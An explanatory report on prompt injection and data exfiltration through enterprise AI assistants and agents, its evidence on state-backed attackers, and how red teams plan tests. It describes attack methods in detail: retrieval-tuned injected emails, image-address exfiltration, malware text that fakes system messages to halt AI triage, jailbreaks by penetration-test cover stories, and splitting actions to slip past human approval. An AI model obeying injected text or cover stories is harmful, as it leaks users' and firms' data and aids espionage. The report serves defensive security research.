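# Red teaming enterprise AI applications against state-backed attackers who use prompts to steal data

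## How text can make an enterprise AI application leak data

An enterprise AI application connects a language model to an organisation's data or tools. Examples include an office assistant that answers questions from a company's mail and files, a support chatbot, and a coding agent (an agent is a model that can take actions through tools, such as sending email or running code). Some of the text the model receives comes from people outside the organisation, who send emails, share documents and publish web pages. That text can include a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. If the model can also read confidential files, the attacker can use the model for exfiltration, which means moving data from inside an organisation to a place the attacker controls.

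Companies look for this weakness with red teams, which are people or programs that attack a system with its owner's permission. Some red teams work with state-backed attackers in mind. These are hacking groups that work for a government or have its direction or support, and they can often be more patient than thieves who want quick money. The data leaks by the same route with both kinds of attacker.

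### One request through an office assistant

Suppose that Marta, a buyer at a company that makes pumps, asks the assistant in her mail program which delivery dates the company agreed with a supplier in Rotterdam. Microsoft's training material for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant, describes how that product handles such a request, and other assistants follow much the same path:

1. The application takes Marta's question. It already holds a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's message.
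2. The application searches Marta's mail, chats and files for passages that bear on the question. This step is retrieval (Microsoft's word is "grounding"). In a common design, a separate model turns the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers, and the application picks the few passages whose numbers lie closest to the question's.
3. The application joins the system prompt, the earlier conversation, the question and the passages into a single input and sends it to the model.
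4. The model produces an answer. Copilot then runs security and privacy checks on it, and may search again.
5. The application displays the answer to Marta, or carries out a tool call that the model has written, such as a command to send an email. In an agent, the result of the tool call goes back into the input and the cycle starts over.

Outside text enters at the second step. The assistant is useful to Marta because it can read the supplier's emails in her mailbox, but the mailbox also holds emails from everyone else who has her address. NVIDIA's AI red team commonly finds that when retrieval covers a user's mail, anyone who knows this can add text to what the model reads by emailing the user. Email is the easiest route for outside text, but there are others. Microsoft (2025), in an account of its own defences, adds shared documents, web pages and the data that tools return, and notes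 that the attacker needs no special file format, so a plain text file is enough.

Access permissions give only limited protection against injected instructions. Copilot reads only what the person asking may already read, so Marta cannot use it to open the chief executive's mail. But an injected instruction runs inside Marta's request, with her permissions, so the attacker, who has no account at the company, doesn't need one.

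The application must first retrieve the attacker's text, an obstacle that early demonstrations tended to skip by assuming the text was already in front of the model. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested this obstacle in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* by planting malicious text in eleven standard document collections and asking ordinary questions. The search never returned the planted text, because genuine documents always matched the question better. Once they had tuned the text to a particular question, the search returned it nearly every time, and the tuning cost as little as 21 cents a question. In a test system built around GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a single tuned email then led the model to send out login keys in about 80% of trials. The attacker has to guess the question in advance, so the attack favours somebody who knows what the victim is working on.

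### Why the model has no firm boundary

Nothing in step 3 forces the model to treat the system prompt as instructions and the supplier's email only as data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this problem with an older one, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form on a website and the database executes them. Developers can prevent SQL injection completely by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent protection, because they predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and at that level there is no difference between instructions and data.

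The comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection is disputed. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the two flaws as similar because both involve data and instructions sharing a channel. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls that he named prompt injection after SQL injection for this reason. David C accepts the resemblance but thinks it misleads security staff into waiting for a fix like the one for SQL injection, which may never come. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a component with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but he argues that anyone designing a system around a language model has to assume the confusion will sometimes happen and limit the damage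 it can do.

Developers label the parts of a model's input with special markers, or role tags, that show which text comes from the system prompt, the user or a tool. Training teaches the model to give these sources different authority, but the model can still give text the wrong authority despite its label. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) investigates why. The researchers wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in each of five role tags, then trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which tag surrounded a passage. Because the wording was the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only the trace that the tags leave.

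They then applied it to 200 real conversations with the tags switched, so that text a user had written sat inside a tool tag, much as an attacker's request would in a retrieved email. Across four models, the internal activity still registered this text as user text with a probability of 76 to 88%, and as tool output with a probability of less than 20%. The models identified who was speaking by how the text sounded rather than by its tag.

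The misreading also correlated with real leaks. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a secret file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the measured confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. Only the framing around the command varied, so this is better evidence than a correlation alone. Ye and colleagues covered models of 20 to 120 billion parameters in the classifier study and left larger ones to later work, so its percentages may not hold for the biggest commercial models.

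Models don't obey every planted command either. In a separate experiment by the same researchers, a standard injection in a web page succeeded in at most 2% of attempts on every model but one, where it succeeded in 26%. Ye and colleagues think this is largely because the models saw such attacks in training and recognise the pattern. That helps against familiar attacks but much less against new wording, and an attacker can keep trying new wording.

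### Direct injection, indirect injection and their neighbours

Direct injection is prompt injection sent by the person using the application, such as a customer who persuades a support chatbot to reveal its system prompt. In indirect injection, the attacker places the text in content that the application reads later, such as an email, document or web page, and the user is the victim. NIST distinguishes the two by whether the attacker uses the ability to query the model or control over a resource the model will read. Some cases fall between the two, such as when a user copies a passage from an attacker's website and pastes it into a chatbot without noticing the instruction inside it.

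That last example comes from *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), which introduced indirect injection and gave the first account of it against real applications. Until then, most people assumed that the attacker would type the prompt. The researchers built mock assistants with access to search, email, an address book and a memory, and they also attacked two commercial products. Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, could read whatever page was open in the user's browser. Invisible instructions on the page steered the chatbot, usually for the rest of the conversation, and requests that its filter blocked when a user typed them went through when they came from the page. GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, was harder to attack. Injection through a comment in someone else's code was possible, but it worked much less well when that code was part of a larger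 program.

"Not What You've Signed Up For" describes a data-theft demonstration in which Bing Chat coaxed a user into giving their real name, then offered a link with the name built into its address. The paper suggests that nation-states could use this method to identify journalists or whistle-blowers, but it reports no case of a government doing so. The demonstrations provided example conversations rather than success rates, and the mock assistants ran on prepared content. They showed that the attack was possible, but not how often it would work.

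Jailbreaking means getting a model to break its content rules. It is a different problem from prompt injection, though people often use that name for both. A user who persuades a chatbot to explain how to make napalm has jailbroken it, which embarrasses the vendor but doesn't expose anyone's files. Willison complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as irrelevant to them. The two can overlap, since an attacker can use a jailbreak as part of an injection. A company with data to protect needs to know whose instructions the model followed.

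Ordinary software flaws should also be distinguished from prompt injection. NVIDIA's red team often finds that the retrieval store doesn't correctly restrict who can read each document. The original folder may have had the wrong permissions, the application may have copied the documents using an account that could read everything, or a change in access rights may have been slow to reach the store. A clerk at Marta's company might then ask an innocent question about pay and receive the directors' salaries. This leak involves no injection, and an engineer can fix the flaw completely. Until then, an attacker can also use it, because an injected instruction can reach whatever the faulty permissions expose.

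### Three conditions for theft

An injection that succeeds doesn't necessarily steal anything. Willison gives three conditions which, taken together, let an attacker take data, and he calls the combination the "lethal trifecta":

- the application has access to private data;
- it is exposed to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker can influence;
- it has an outbound channel, any route by which its output can reach an outside server.

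The outbound channel is the least obvious of these. Even an assistant that only displays answers can have one if those answers include images from the web. To display such an image, a browser or mail program must request it from the server that holds it, and the request contains the image's full address. Part of that address names the server, but the rest can be almost any text, and servers routinely log the addresses people request.

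An attacker can therefore inject an instruction for the model to find private data and include in its answer an image whose address contains the attacker's server name followed by the data. Marta sees at most a broken image, but her browser has already requested that address, which puts the data in the attacker's log. She didn't have to click anything. If the application also retrieved the attacker's email without her having to open it, this is a zero-click attack, one in which the victim doesn't need to open or click anything the attacker sent. EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, was a zero-click attack.

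Microsoft describes three further channels. A link works like an image, except that the user has to click it. A tool call can send the data directly, for example by writing it to a public code repository. A covert channel lets the attacker infer information by observing whether the application did something. For example, if a tool runs only when the answer to a question is yes, the attacker learns one bit of information by seeing whether it runs.

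The security researcher Johann Rehberger published on the image problem in mid-2023, and NVIDIA's red team was still finding it in new applications years later. Willison's list of products with leaks of this general type has fourteen entries between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Anthropic's Claude app for the iPhone. He writes that vendors fixed nearly all of the leaks promptly, usually by closing the outbound channel. Such fixes, for instance loading images only from approved servers, left the models as open to injection as before.

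Three invented cases illustrate the conditions. In the first, Marta's assistant can read her contracts and also reads mail from strangers. If her mail program loads images from any server, all three conditions hold, and an outsider who writes the right email may get the supplier's prices.

The second is a coding agent at a software firm. The firm lets it read private source code, has it work through bug reports that anyone on the internet can file, and allows it to post proposed changes to a public project. Each of these is a reasonable thing to want from a coding agent. Together they let an attacker file a bug report with an instruction inside it and wait for private code to appear in a public proposal. Blocking images would make no difference, because here the outbound channel is one of the agent's normal tools. (Willison describes a real exploit of almost this shape against GitHub's official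 connector for agents.)

The third example is adapted from one by David C. A recruitment system reads applicants' CVs, can access the other candidates' files, and shows a recruiter a score out of 100. It displays no links or images and has no tools. One applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to give full marks. The injection may well succeed, and the firm may interview the wrong person, but the other candidates' files don't leak because the system has no outbound channel.

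Now suppose a developer, for convenience, makes any score above 80 trigger an automatic invitation. The applicant can see whether an invitation arrives. A hidden instruction could make the score depend on a fact in someone else's file, and each application would then leak one bit. This is a very slow way to steal data, but the tool now has an outbound channel, and the people who approved the change probably did not think of it as a security decision.

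Willison's conditions fit indirect injection best. When the attacker is the user, as with a public chatbot, two of them are met almost automatically, because the attacker's own message is the untrusted content and the chatbot's reply takes the data out. The remaining condition is that the chatbot can reach private data. If it can, the attack may need little skill. NIST notes that asking an application to repeat its retrieved documents can be enough. The conditions also cover only data theft. An assistant that can send mail might send a colleague a malicious link in Marta's name without any private data leaving the company.

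### What a red team does

NIST's glossary defines a *red team* as a group with permission to imitate a potential adversary's attack on an organisation, in order to show what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders. A penetration test is usually narrower. In one NIST definition, assessors working under specific constraints try to defeat a system's security features. According to ATO Pathways' copy of NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, a red-team exercise extends penetration testing by examining the whole organisation and its ability to defend itself, and may include deceiving staff by email or telephone. However, in another definition from NIST's glossary, penetration testers also imitate real attacks, and companies use both names for much the same work.

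A model benchmark runs a fixed set of test inputs through a model and reports a score. The score is useful for comparing models but is weak evidence about a particular product. If Marta's assistant and the recruitment tool used the same model, an identical injection would leak contracts from the assistant and nothing from the recruitment tool. A good score can also overstate how well the model itself resists attacks. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which human red-teamers who could adapt their attacks succeeded close to 100% of the time against models with nearly perfect benchmark results.

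*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's AI red team up to October 2024. It advises starting from the harm and working backwards to the ways an adversary could cause it. It also reports that simple attacks, written by hand and combined with weaknesses elsewhere in the system, often worked as well as mathematically optimised ones or better. In one operation, the team injected text to learn which internal functions an application had, used an indirect injection to make it write a script that called them, and ran the script to take private user data. Testing the model alone would have missed most of these steps.

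At Marta's company, a benchmark would test the model on several hundred injection texts and measure how many it followed. A penetration tester might have two weeks to get past the assistant's image filter. A red team would aim to get the supplier's prices out of the company, starting with only an outside email account and trying whatever the rules of the exercise allowed. It would also record whether anyone at the company noticed. Other teams normally fix the problems a red team finds. At Microsoft, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the red team identifies the risks and the product teams have the resources to fix them.

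## What state-backed attackers have done with prompt injection

Red teams rehearse attacks in which a state-backed group uses prompt injection to steal data from a victim's AI application, but Google's threat reports of February and May 2026 and Trend Micro's review of the first half of that year describe no such case. State-backed groups do now use language models throughout their work, and a piece of malware that researchers link to North Korea contains a prompt injection.

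Attacks that involve an AI model differ in whose model it is and what the attacker wants from it. A hacker who has a chatbot polish a phishing email is using the model as a tool, and the target company need not use AI at all. A hacker who hides text in malware so that an AI tool gives up on examining the file wants a defender's model to fail. A hacker who emails an employee text that makes her AI assistant send out contracts wants the data that the victim's model can read.

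Security writers often confuse prompt injection with attackers' own use of AI. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) opens by saying the fight began with prompt injection into enterprise AI systems, but gives no example of it. The state-backed groups whose use of AI it describes were all using AI as a tool. A caption in the May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also confuses the two. A group that Google tracks as UNC2814 told Gemini, Google's model, to act as a security expert so that it would help look for flaws in routers. The caption calls this "a simple form of prompt injection", but it is a jailbreak, because the group was the model's user and nobody else's application was involved.

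### AI as the attacker's own tool

In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, disclosed the best-known case. Two months earlier it had noticed suspicious use of its coding agent, Claude Code, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into several. Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025) explains that the campaign was new because the AI carried out attacks itself as well as advising on them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in at a few decision points.

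Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the operators told it that it was doing a defensive test for a legitimate security firm, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Other groups have used similar cover stories. APT31, a group based in China, told Gemini it was a security researcher trying out a tool, then had the model analyse test results against specific American targets. TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026), the Trend Micro review, describes an unidentified group, possibly the China-aligned Earth Lamia, that ran Claude Code inside the network of an organisation in Thailand and claimed to be doing an authorised penetration test. The agent scanned the network, tried several known exploits and harvested passwords.

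The story is hard for a model to reject, because real penetration testers make the same requests and the model can't check who gave permission. It doesn't always work, though. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February 2026 that Gemini refused when UNC795, another group based in China, tried to create capabilities that broke Google's rules.

That February report described fairly ordinary help, such as writing code, researching targets and reading up on published flaws. By May the group had seen the North Korean hackers APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. It had also seen a suspected Chinese group use two agent-based attack tools against a Japanese technology firm and a large cybersecurity platform in East Asia.

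Google's findings of autumn 2026 continue in this direction. SecurityWeek's account of the September report names several groups:

- Basin Castle, linked to China, used models to profile valuable targets, write and translate phishing messages, build malware and fix commands that failed after a break-in.
- Ravine Castle, also linked to China, used Gemini at every stage of its attacks. It also researched how to anonymise leaked data before passing it to journalists and influencers.
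- APT42, which Iran backs, used AI to find email addresses and to write believable pretexts in local languages.
- Midnight Neptune, linked to North Korea, used it to support cryptocurrency theft.

The November report contains what Google believes is the first attack that AI ran from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that compares widely used software before and after each security patch, works out what flaw the patch closed, writes an exploit and launches it. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. Google named no state or group, and it based its attribution to Russian speakers on Russian-language comments in the code. The report also mentions a China-linked group that was building an automated attack framework, probably for espionage.

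Microsoft Threat Intelligence found in *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (October 2026) that North Korean groups were expanding their use of AI across their operations, though some were much further along than others. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat group, said in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that all threat actors now use it in some capacity.

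All of this makes attackers faster, and some of it ends in stolen data. But the hackers control this kind of agent from the start, so they don't need prompt injection to take it over, and a company with no AI products could still be a target.

### macOS.Gaslight and the analyst's AI

Security companies receive more suspicious files than their analysts can read, so some use a language model for the first review, called triage. The model reads text and code extracted from the file and reports what the program seems to do. The author of a malicious file controls much of what the model reads, which makes triage an obvious place for indirect injection.

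*macOS.Gaslight* (2026), by the security company SentinelOne's research team, SentinelLABS, documents an attempt to exploit this. In June 2026, the team analysed an implant (malware that stays on a machine and follows remote instructions) for Macs. Its operators can run commands on the victim's computer, copy files, and collect browser data, command histories and the file in which macOS stores passwords. The implant sends the stolen data out through the messaging service Telegram.

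The implant also contains about 3.5 kilobytes of text that has no function on the victim's computer. The text is made up of 38 fake system messages about expired sessions, a lack of memory or disk space, and security problems in the analysis itself. It imitates the formatting that a triage program puts around a sample before passing the sample to the model. If the imitation works, the model treats the messages as evidence of a fault in its own system and stops, cuts its analysis short or refuses to continue.

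This is the confusion that Ye and colleagues measured, in which a model judges who is speaking by how the text sounds. Stealing data through the model would require all three of Willison's conditions, but this attack requires only exposure to untrusted content, because the attacker wants the model to fail and doesn't need the data it can read. The implant steals data by ordinary means, and the injection is meant to help it go unnoticed.

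SentinelLABS has high confidence that the implant belongs to a cluster of North Korea-aligned activity, but the published evidence is fairly thin. XProtect, the malware scanner built into macOS, detects the file under a rule from the BONZAI family, which SentinelLABS associates with North Korea. A related sample from the same family also triggers a second Apple rule that SentinelLABS ties to North Korean activity. The rule for the implant matches only the file's hash, a fingerprint of that exact file, so the match alone is not evidence of shared code. The attribution therefore depends heavily on Apple's reasons for putting the file in that family and on SentinelLABS's earlier work linking the family to North Korea. The implant also disguises itself as an Apple system service, as earlier North Korean malware has done, but this is common in other Mac malware too.

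Nobody has shown that the trick works. SentinelLABS examined the file without running it and doesn't report testing the 38 messages against a triage tool. Somebody uploaded the sample on May 22 to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines, and a month later those engines still didn't flag it. That isn't evidence about the injection either way, since static antivirus engines look for known patterns and don't follow instructions. The trick could also backfire if a triage tool that keeps stopping on one file draws a person's attention to it, although an unfinished analysis might get lost in a queue of thousands.

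Prompt injection had appeared in malware before Gaslight. In 2025 the security company Check Point described a Windows program, apparently a proof of concept, that contained a single injected instruction meant to get it past AI-based detection. Two later pieces of malware carried a short header or string for a similar purpose. Gaslight's injection is more elaborate, with a long sequence of messages built around the way triage tools format their input. If the attribution is right, state-aligned developers have written an indirect injection with some care and shipped it in working malware. In the findings SentinelLABS and Google have published, this is the closest these groups have come to the attack on Marta's assistant.

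### Is there an attributed case of data theft?

Google Threat Intelligence Group gave the most direct answer in February 2026, when it said it had seen no advanced persistent threat (a well-resourced group that usually works for a state) make "direct attacks" on leading models or on products built with generative AI. The statement appears in a discussion of people who query a model in order to train a copy of it, so "direct attacks" may not include an email planted to manipulate someone else's assistant. Google can monitor its own Gemini closely, and its Mandiant unit investigates break-ins for clients, but it has little view of attacks on another vendor's assistant unless a victim asks for help.

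The May edition is more useful, because Google Threat Intelligence Group separated AI as a tool from AI as a target. The state-backed groups appear under the first heading. The second covers malicious add-ons for an AI agent called OpenClaw, and code packages that the criminal group TeamPCP had compromised. An appendix uses MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, to classify the techniques Google had observed. The appendix lists jailbreaking and compromised AI software, but not prompt injection against a victim's application. Elsewhere, the edition mentions prompt injection as a way to steal secrets that a badly written add-on leaves exposed.

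TrendAI covers groups aligned with China, North Korea, Russia and Iran from January to June 2026 and describes no such case either. It advises defenders to watch for attackers who use coding assistants and agents already installed on a company's machines, but attackers who can do this have usually broken in already. For the later months, neither SecurityWeek's account of Google's September report nor Otto's account of the November one mentions a case.

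The sources reviewed here contain no case in which a theft from an enterprise AI application by prompt injection was publicly attributed to a state-backed group. Another vendor may have evidence of one, or may have published it somewhere less prominent. The demonstrations by Greshake and colleagues and the many product leaks on Willison's list show that the attack can work, but they don't document a government using it.

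### Injections on the open web

Anyone can search the public web for indirect injections, which provides some evidence about who is trying them. In April 2026 Google published *AI threats in the wild*. It searched Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots that each cover 2 to 3 billion web pages. The researchers first looked for phrases common in known injections. Most of the hits were articles and research papers about prompt injection, so they had Gemini judge whether each suspicious passage fit the page's subject or looked out of place. People then reviewed what remained.

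Much of the prompt injection that Google's researchers found was harmless, such as pranks that told an AI to change its tone or requests that a summary include extra context. Some site owners wanted AI tools to recommend their business or to stay away from their site. A small number of injections aimed to steal data, and these were less sophisticated than the rest. Google's example was a site owner running an experiment. The researchers saw no significant use of the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025.

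Google found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Without a count of pages, the importance of that growth is hard to judge, since a rise from 50 pages to 66 would also be 32%. The method would miss any injection that avoided familiar phrases, and the archive leaves out most social media and everything behind a login.

*Fooling AI Agents*, published the month before by Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, was more alarming. It concluded that attackers were actively weaponising indirect injection. The researchers used data from the company's security products to identify 22 techniques for hiding or phrasing injected text. The most common aim was to make an AI produce irrelevant output (28.6% of detections), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). About 85% of the injections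 relied on persuasion, such as posing as an administrator, rather than on technically disguising the wording.

Unit 42 presents twelve cases in detail. One page, for a scam advertisement, contained 24 injection attempts aimed at AI systems that review ads. Other injections were meant to make an agent buy running shoes, send $5,000 to a PayPal account or print the word "cabbage" five million times. Only one of the twelve cases was an attempt to get confidential information. It used a line in the footer of a personal website that asked for a company's contact data.

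Unit 42 ranks the injections by what the attacker intended because it has "limited defensive visibility" into which ones succeed. A page that tells an agent to delete a database counts as critical even if no agent ever obeyed it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which an injection like the one in the scam ad fooled a working AI ad reviewer.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the counts that the two companies leave out. The researchers examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one address in 100,000. They also ran 5,200 experiments with 13 models to test whether models follow the injected instructions. Smaller models that received the page as plain text complied most often, at up to 8%. Compliance was lower when models received the page with its structure intact.

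Researchers disagree somewhat about whether anyone is organising these injections. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, the security company Forcepoint verified ten injections on live sites, including an attempt to steal API keys (passwords that programs use). Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares that report with Google's sweep. Neither team found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint's researchers thought that identical templates on several domains suggested organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues also found that a few templates account for most injections, but the purposes they list include protecting content and detecting AI bots. Site owners who copy a snippet from one another would produce the same pattern, so shared templates are only weak evidence of a campaign and don't indicate that a state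 is involved.

These measurements are weak evidence about espionage in any case. A group that wants one company's contracts has no reason to publish its injection where Google can find it when it can email the text to Marta. State-backed groups sometimes hijack websites their targets visit, but a monthly archive could easily miss a page that carried hostile text for a few days.

### Easier routes or missing evidence

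One explanation for the missing case is that state-backed groups don't need prompt injection. TrendAI's review describes many other methods that worked. Pawn Storm, a Russia-aligned group also known as APT28, used a previously unknown flaw in Microsoft Office to run its code with almost no action by the victim. Another Russia-aligned group spent months exploiting a known flaw in WinRAR, a program for compressed files. The flaw remained usable because WinRAR doesn't update itself and many people never installed the fix. North Korean hackers took over the account of a developer who maintains a JavaScript library with more than 100 million downloads a week, and published versions containing malware.

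Each of these gives the attacker a foothold on a computer and access to whatever its user can open. An injected email gives the attacker only the data in a single answer, and only if the assistant retrieves the email and follows its instructions. Google's researchers make a similar argument about effort and reward. They say indirect injection used to look exotic and difficult, and compromised AI systems often failed to carry out the malicious action reliably.

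AI has also made conventional attacks easier. According to Otto, Google counted 22 previously unknown flaws under attack in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. A group that has plenty of these flaws to exploit has less reason to rely on an assistant reading a planted prompt.

This argument explains why a group could do without prompt injection, but state-backed groups often try several methods at once, and some are very patient. TrendAI describes one China-aligned group that exchanges emails with its targets for weeks, under invented corporate identities, before it sends any malware. That group would have a good idea of what its targets were about to ask an assistant, which an attacker needs to know for the retrieval attack by Chang and colleagues. Google's researchers also expect injection to become more attractive to attackers, because AI systems can now do more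 for whoever controls them and AI agents have lowered the cost of an attack.

The other explanation is that thefts have happened and nobody recognised them. Suppose the supplier's prices left Marta's company inside an image address. An investigator would find no malware on her computer and no strange login, because the assistant acted with her permissions. To reconstruct the theft, the investigator would need a record of the passages the assistant retrieved, its complete answer including the image address, and the request her browser then made. If the company keeps only her question and the visible reply, the investigator will see a normal conversation with a broken image. The email that caused the leak is still in Marta's mailbox, but nobody has a reason to look for it.

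Attribution would be even harder. SentinelLABS could compare a file with earlier North Korean malware, and Google had comments in the attackers' code. An injection may leave only a paragraph of English text and the address of a rented server, so a company could discover and report the theft without ever learning who was behind it.

This explanation would fit any absence of evidence, even if no thefts had happened. The case that attackers have easier routes is stronger, because TrendAI and Google have documented those routes in use, whereas the case for hidden thefts rests on reasoning about what investigators would need. State-backed groups probably steal far less through prompt injection than through stolen passwords and unpatched software, but it would be a mistake to assume they steal nothing this way. A red team that copies such a group has to take the injection itself from researchers'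 demonstrations.

Searching stored email with the method Google applied to web pages would do more to settle the matter than searching the web again. Google's researchers chose the public web partly because it is easy to observe. Private mailboxes are much harder to study. Email providers are best placed to search them for injected text, and two of these providers, Microsoft and Google, also sell the assistants that read the mail.

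## Planning a test around a state-backed attacker

Adversary emulation is a red-team test that copies the goals, resources and methods of a particular kind of attacker. No data theft by prompt injection has been publicly attributed to a state-backed group, so testers have no known case to copy. They can still copy much of what such groups do before and after an injection, including how they choose a target, how long they wait, what they learn beforehand and how hard they try to go unnoticed. Most of the planning consists of turning a vague description ("a patient foreign intelligence service") into conditions that testers can follow, such as twelve weeks, forty emails and no account on the target's systems.

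The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU framework* (2025) gives detailed rules for how a financial firm should have testers attack its live systems, imitating a real group of attackers. Little in the rules depends on the target being a bank, and they fit an AI office assistant fairly well.

### From the attacker's habits to test conditions

The test needs a specific target, such as the drawings for a particular submarine. The ECB calls such targets flags, and testers must define them in the plan before they start. A state-backed group that wants those drawings has only a few companies to choose from, and if an attempt fails, it will probably try the same company again. An ordinary thief can send one email to ten thousand companies and keep whatever comes back. North Korean groups that steal cryptocurrency behave more like the thief, so planners should decide which kind of group they mean.

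State-backed attackers can be patient, so a realistic test needs time. The ECB requires at least 12 weeks of active testing, after roughly four to six weeks of gathering intelligence and two to three weeks of writing the plan. An email planted for an AI office assistant does nothing until someone asks a question that leads the assistant to retrieve it. That might take a day or two months, so a one-week test will miss the slower cases.

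The plan should also set the number of attempts the red team gets. A model can respond differently to the same input each time, so even a small chance of success per email adds up over repeated attempts. The number shouldn't be huge, though, because a group that wants to stay unseen can't send thousands of strange emails to one firm. But it can often buy a subscription to the same assistant and rehearse on it as often as it likes. A fair test therefore gives the red team unlimited practice on a separate copy and a small number of attempts against the real one.

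State-backed groups may know a lot about a company before they send anything, and a red team can't lawfully steal the same information. The ECB lets the company supply it, provided that an advanced attacker with more time and no legal limits could have obtained it. In a test of an AI assistant, the useful facts are project names, who works on what, and how staff phrase their questions, because they help an attacker write an email that the assistant's search will return.

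Some attackers start with a foothold in a supplier or a staff account. Intrinsec's *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas*, a security company's review of incidents and research, describes one such case from June 2026. A North Korean group put malware into more than 80 packages of Mastra, a framework for building AI software, to steal developers' credentials. A red team needn't spend weeks breaking in itself. The ECB allows a "leg-up", meaning access or information that the firm gives to testers who would otherwise be stuck. The firm may not hand over the flags (the testers' targets) or switch off security controls, and testers must log every leg-up.

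The attacker's starting position can change the result. An email from a real supplier's account may get past filters that distrust unknown senders, and it fits into a conversation that the assistant already retrieves. The red team should therefore test and report attacks from an outside mailbox separately from attacks from the supplier's mailbox.

State-backed attackers prefer to stay unseen, so the firm doesn't tell its monitoring team about the test. A small control team inside the firm knows and keeps the test secret until the active phase ends. The secrecy lets the firm learn whether anyone would notice an attack, and it gives the testers a reason to be quiet. If an employee catches them, the control team can propose a way to continue in secret. As a last resort, the testers and defenders can work through the rest of the scenario together.

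Under the ECB's rules, test scenarios should normally rest on evidence of what real attackers do. However, one of the three scenarios in a test may be a "scenario-X", which can use methods that the intelligence team expects but nobody has yet seen. Given the published record, state-backed data theft by prompt injection through an office assistant probably belongs there. The other two scenarios would then cover phishing and attacks on unpatched software, which such groups are known to use.

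### Microsoft's planning scheme

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe Microsoft's operations under five headings, which also work as an outline for a plan:

- System: the whole application under test, including whatever is connected to the model.
- Actor: the person the team imitates, who may be an attacker or an ordinary user.
- Tactics, techniques and procedures: the stages of the attack, the method at each stage, and the steps someone would need to reproduce it.
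- Weakness: the flaw that makes the attack possible.
- Impact: the harm that follows.

One example is an assistant that summarises email. A scammer (the actor) sends a message containing a hidden instruction (the technique). The model fails to distinguish the message from its developer's instructions (the weakness) and shows the user a malicious link. The impact depends on the link, which might send data to the attacker or install malware. Separating the weakness from the impact is useful because a company can limit the impact without fixing the weakness.

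The team's most useful lesson for data theft is that planners should assume a model that receives untrusted text can produce any output, and will output any private information that is also in its input. Testers who accept this can examine what the application does with a bad answer instead of spending the whole test proving that someone can fool the model.

The test should also suit the model's capability. When Microsoft tested its Phi-3 models, the larger ones were generally better at following instructions, which may also make them more likely to follow malicious ones. A small model may not be able to interpret an encoded instruction, in which case testing it with one is a waste of time. A firm that moves its assistant to a more capable model should therefore repeat the test, even if nothing else has changed.

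Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn against overlooking ordinary security flaws. They cite researchers who reconstructed encrypted answers from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot by observing token lengths in network traffic. The attack exploited the way the answers were transmitted rather than a weakness in the model, so only more secure transmission could stop it. A state that can watch its target's network traffic might prefer this method to emailing a malicious prompt.

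The team wants defenders to make an attack take more money and effort, ideally far more than the stolen data is worth to the attacker, since it doesn't expect anyone to make these systems perfectly safe. This is hard to apply to a state because nobody can say what submarine drawings are worth to a rival navy. When the value could be very high, a control that removes a route of attack altogether is more useful than one that makes each attempt less likely to work.

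Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) draws on a further year of tests against deployed agents and adds seven kinds of failure to a list from April 2025. Some of the new ones suit a patient attacker. In "session context contamination", early in a long session, an attacker introduces information that biases the agent's later steps, although no single step looks wrong. In "capability disclosure", the agent reveals details such as the names of its tools or the rules for when it asks a person's permission. Many of the testers' most damaging attacks depended on such details, which they often got just by asking.

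Outside content remained the most reliable entry point. Testers defeated human approval, which requires a person to confirm risky actions, more consistently than any other safeguard. Some people approved requests out of habit. In other cases, the testers split an action into steps that each looked too minor to review. In several attacks, an outside input led to data theft or another serious result with no human involvement after someone had started the agent.

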